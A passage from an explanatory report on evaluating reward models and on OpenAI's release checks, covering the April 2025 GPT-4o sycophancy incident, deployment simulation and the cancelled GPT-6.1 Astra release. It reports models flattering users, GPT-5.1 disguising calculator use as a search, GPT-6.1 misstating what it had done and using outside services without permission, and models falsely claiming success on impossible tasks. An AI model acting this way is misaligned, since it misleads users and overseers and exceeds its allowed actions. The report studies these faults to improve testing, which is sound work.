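Ranking accuracy also counts every mistake equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) work out which mistakes slow down training, which make no difference and which help.

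The formula for a training step shows why some of a reward model's mistakes do more harm than others. An answer that the policy almost never gives has little influence on training, so scoring it wrongly does little harm. An answer that scores below the policy's average generally becomes less likely, and it usually doesn't matter how far below. Mistakes are harmful when a bad answer scores above the average, even if the best answer scores higher.

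A reward model's mistake can help training if it steers the policy away from a mediocre answer. Suppose the policy gives the best answer (true reward 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (0.8) 30% of the time, and bad ones (−1) the rest of the time. The average reward is −0.44. With a step size of 1, training on the true reward raises the best answer's logit by 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 and the mediocre answer's by 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre answer first, and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer's logit rises.

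Shang and colleagues proved this for a simplified policy and saw a similar effect in a real one. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow two rules, one much easier for it than the other. The model could end up learning only the easy rule when each rule earned half a point, but could learn both when it was rewarded only for following both.

They use these results to define harm-aware accuracy. A reward model passes an item if every bad answer scores below the good answer or below the policy's average score on that prompt, whichever is higher. Suppose the good answer scores 1, the best-scoring bad answer 1.5, and the policy's average is 2. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training will make the bad answer rarer. Training will tend to make the good answer rarer too, which the measure ignores. Computing the average requires sampling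 answers from the policy, which takes little compute compared with training it.

Shang and colleagues compared the measures by training four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models each, again with ArmoRM as the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy. But its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 for every policy and was negative in some settings. With only 13 reward models, a correlation has to be about 0.56 to be clearly distinguished from zero, so even harm-aware accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between reward models. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gains much less well than accuracy on the prompts used to train the policy.

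### Checking a benchmark against human votes

All these experiments used either a gold reward model or standard tests in place of people. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared benchmark scores with people's votes on the trained policies.

Researchers chose nine reward models that did well on the first RewardBench. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored all 128,000 answers. For each reward model, the researchers paired its highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-ranked one, then used DPO to train a policy on those pairs. They put the nine policies on the voting site Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 blind votes in six days.

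| Reward model | Policy's Arena score | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Athene, 70B | 1216 | 1206 to 1226 |
| Athene, 8B | 1209 | 1199 to 1219 |
| InternLM2, 7B | 1204 | 1194 to 1212 |
| None (starting policy) | 1178 | 1168 to 1187 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 1173 | 1163 to 1182 |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 1172 | 1163 to 1180 |

Arena scores work like chess ratings, so the best policy, which scored 38 points above the starting policy, would win about 55% of votes between them. Training with four of the nine reward models, including the largest, left the policy slightly below its starting score. Among the nine, reward models with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce policies with lower Arena scores. All nine had high RewardBench scores, so this result covers only a narrow range.

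Frick and colleagues then looked for measures that would have predicted the votes. The best were simple ranking accuracies on 16,038 earlier votes from the same site, and their benchmark had a correlation of 0.77 with the outcome. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The researchers suggest this is because a policy can exploit any one weak area.

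A correlation of 0.77 from nine reward models is imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The real uncertainty is larger, because Frick and colleagues compared many measures on the same nine outcomes. The benchmark, most of the training prompts and the final votes came from the same site, so the results may not hold for other users. They also may not hold for PPO, which carries a greater risk of overoptimisation than DPO trained on a fixed set of answers.

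The method is also expensive. Frick and colleagues don't give a price, but cost limited them to nine reward models, and even with about 2,000 votes per policy they couldn't separate the top three. Once someone has done this work, other developers can use the benchmark cheaply, though the check becomes less relevant as policies and training methods change.

### Deciding before training

Suppose a team has three reward models that score 84, 82 and 30 on RewardBench 2. The team can drop the third. If it plans to use best-of-n, the first is a reasonable choice, though its 2-point lead is small. If it plans to use reinforcement learning, the scores give almost no reason to prefer the first to the second, and a reward model built from the same model family as the policy may be better than both, even with a lower score.

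The team can learn more by sampling several answers to each training prompt from its own policy, scoring them with both reward models, putting the scores on a common scale and comparing the variances. It can also ask raters to compare some of the sampled answers. With 500 comparisons, an accuracy of around 70% has a margin of error of about 4 points, which is enough to find a reward model that does well on the benchmark but poorly on this policy's answers. Breaking the results down by type of prompt would show weak areas, but each type needs enough comparisons of its own.

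Neither test includes the answers that the policy will give after training. To find out whether the reward model overrates those answers, the team has to train a policy for a while and have people judge its answers.

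## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and evaluation before release

People who judge a trained policy's answers may not notice what is wrong with it. OpenAI had people judge an updated version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, before releasing it in April 2025, but the released version still flattered its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

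The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday could clearly see that something was wrong. Late that night, it limited the damage by changing the system prompt, the instructions given to the model with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter note from the days after the rollback.

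### A reward from users' ratings

OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (the company's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like them. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory of a user's earlier conversations and added newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

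A small change in the weights of two rewards can have a large effect on a model's answers. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer gets 2 points from the primary reward and 0 from users' ratings, while a flattering answer gets 1 and 3. With 80% of the weight on the primary reward, the honest answer scores 1.6 and the flattering one 1.4, but with 70% these scores are reversed. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, this change multiplies the odds of the flattering answer over the honest one by e^(0.4/0.1), or about 55. OpenAI has not published its actual rewards or weights.

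Changes that look harmless separately can also do damage together. OpenAI tests many adjustments independently and then combines them in one model. For example, if an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.4, the honest answer still scores higher after any two changes, but the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher after all three.

Unlike the raters OpenAI hired for its earlier projects, users who press these buttons have had no training or instructions, and they are judging advice about their own lives. Their ratings are still useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because users may give one when the model tells them they are right, even if they are wrong.

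### What each check found

The update went through OpenAI's usual checks before release. One was an A/B test, in which a developer gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline tests | Fixed prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
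| Expert testing | Experienced staff talking to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | No blocking problem reported |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |
| Sycophancy test | Not part of the release process | None |

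People at OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work had become a release test. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had tests for deception and false claims but used them mostly to track progress rather than to stop a launch.

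OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against a few testers' unease. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

### Why the A/B test missed the fault

Training had made the model more likely to give answers that earned a thumbs-up, and the A/B test then counted thumbs-ups. An update could earn the same total by giving better advice or by flattering people. A larger test would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether better advice or flattery caused it, much as adding reward models to an ensemble does not remove an error they all share.

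With some invented numbers, a good A/B result can even be a slight warning. Suppose one update in five makes the model more sycophantic. Users favour 70% of the sound updates and, because flattery is pleasant, 95% of the sycophantic ones. Among updates that users favour, the sycophantic share is

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 25%

The good result raises the probability of a fault from 20% to 25%. If expert testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 10% of sound ones, their unease alone would raise the probability from 20% to 60%. A vague impression can be better evidence than a precise measurement if it depends on something other than users' approval.

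The ratings were also weak evidence because people usually give them before they can know whether the advice was good, like the shoppers who rated Liang and colleagues' chatbots before learning what they had bought. OpenAI likewise blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

But user feedback also helped expose the fault. OpenAI monitored it, among other signals, over the weekend after the rollout, and the problem was clear within two days. OpenAI doesn't explain why the full release revealed what the A/B test had missed. The reason may be that far more people were using the model and could describe the flattery in written complaints, which they couldn't do with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If so, the mistake was relying on approval totals, and users in the test might have revealed the problem earlier if someone had asked them about it or read a sample of their conversations.

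### What remains uncertain about the cause

OpenAI's explanation of the cause is tentative, although it knows which rewards it added, which tests it ran and what they found. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed, and it wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect.

To settle the question, OpenAI would have to retrain the update without the thumbs reward, then without each of the other changes, and measure sycophancy each time. It reported no such experiment. The incident is therefore good evidence of a gap in OpenAI's release checks, but weaker evidence of how much harm a reward based on user ratings does. It is also not entirely clear from the two notes what was new about the use of thumbs ratings. The first note says OpenAI already used them to teach its models,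 while the second describes them as an additional reward in this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way.

OpenAI promised several changes:

- Problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality can now block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process, and expert testing gets more weight.
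- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and lists their known limitations.

In the first note, OpenAI also said it would weight feedback much more toward long-term satisfaction. It did not promise in either note to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

### Sycophancy scores after the rollback

Three months later, OpenAI published sycophancy measurements in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for its next major model. OpenAI had scored answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts chosen because they could provoke bad answers, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better).

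OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of the fast model's answers to real users during early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. This corrected the main weakness of the April test by examining what the model wrote as well as whether people liked it.

The baseline for these figures is the GPT-4o version in use that summer, not the one OpenAI had withdrawn. For real use, OpenAI gave only the relative fall in sycophancy, so a drop of 75% could be from 40% of answers to 10%, or from 4% to 1%. The sycophancy score is also a proxy reward, which a model can learn to exploit. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that obvious flattery is worse in the short term, but that training against it could eventually teach models to flatter people without their noticing. The fall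 in real use is evidence that the model hadn't only learned the test prompts, but it can't rule out flattery that the scoring misses.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, some users made the opposite complaint, that the new model was stiff and robotic, according to the data company Surge AI. OpenAI then made GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question". In its announcement, quoted in the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI said that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy, but it published no scores with it. OpenAI was therefore measuring sycophancy even for a minor change of tone, though it had not done so for the April update.

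In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance, a research topic that had been missing from the release process in April. Later reports are less informative about sycophancy. The table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists sections on mental health, false claims and deceiving users, but none of the headings on model safety or alignment mentions sycophancy, though some of the tests may still cover it.

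Testing by other developers could help, because they don't share OpenAI's training rewards. Anthropic tested several OpenAI models in 2025, including GPT-4o, and expected such tests to catch behaviour that ordinary testing with real users tends to miss. However, the GPT-4o results in VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* concern the model's willingness to help with misuse, which is a different fault from flattery.

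### Replaying real conversations before release

A test for sycophancy can't find a fault that nobody has thought of. To look for such faults, OpenAI now replays real conversations through a new model before release, a method it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
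2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Have an automated system search the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another language model count how often each known kind occurs, and use the count to predict the rate after release.
5. If the release goes ahead, repeat the count on real conversations and compare.

Users never see the new answers, so their approval doesn't affect the result. The prompts are also typical of real use, whereas developers usually choose test prompts to look for a particular fault.

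In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by at least half and the simulation could be compared with an older set of difficult prompts. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases, and the older prompts did so in 7. The method would also have revealed a new fault in GPT-5.1 before its release, which was that the model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

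For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but the planned statistical test found no overall advantage. The simulation did better where rates had changed substantially, which is when a developer most needs a warning. Its worst forecast was for the calculator fault, where it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software around the model.

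The method might have caught the flattery in the April update, because it was common enough for users to notice within days. But someone would still have had to recognise it as a fault. OpenAI's announcement gives lying about tools and producing sexual content as examples of what the method counts, and doesn't mention sycophancy. The graders are also language models and could share the policy's errors.

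Gradual effects are harder to simulate. In a replayed conversation, the new model writes only one answer, and the older model wrote everything before it. If a flattering model would make a user more confident with each reply, the replay won't contain the messages that user would have gone on to write. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. Rare faults are also easy to miss. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

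A low fault rate on ordinary tasks can also give false reassurance about unusual ones. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another LessWrong commentary, *GPT-6 Astra*, objects to drawing general conclusions about a model's alignment from counts like these.

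### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

By September 2026, OpenAI could withhold a model from its own staff based on alignment test results. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Later that month, OpenAI cancelled a public release because of poor results on alignment tests.

The model was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. It was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She also said it was worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission,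 sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

Zeff's report does not trace either fault to human feedback, so the case provides evidence about release decisions but little about the quality of learned rewards.

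An A/B test could easily have missed the dishonesty, because a user who can't see what the model did may be pleased to hear that a task is finished. A test can avoid this problem by making the task impossible, so that the tester knows any claim of success is false. The GPT-5 report describes several such tests. OpenAI disabled the model's tools, blocked its network access or left out an image the question referred to, then counted how often the model pretended to have succeeded. On the coding tasks, GPT-5's reasoning model deceived the user 17% of the time, compared with 47% for the earlier model o3. With the image missing, the rates were 9% and 87%.

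OpenAI has since extended its checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. The day before publishing it, OpenAI released the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a later model that again includes a section on deception.

Nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell whether cancelling GPT-6.1 prevented much harm. OpenAI can compare the forecasts from deployment simulation with real use only if it releases the model, so for a cancelled model there is no comparable record of which forecasts were false alarms. The decision also tested only part of what OpenAI promised in 2025. OpenAI has said it would now block a launch on evidence like that for the GPT-4o update, which had good test results but made a few testers uneasy. GPT-6.1 had done badly on tests designed to measure its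 faults, so OpenAI didn't have to rely on testers' unease to cancel it.
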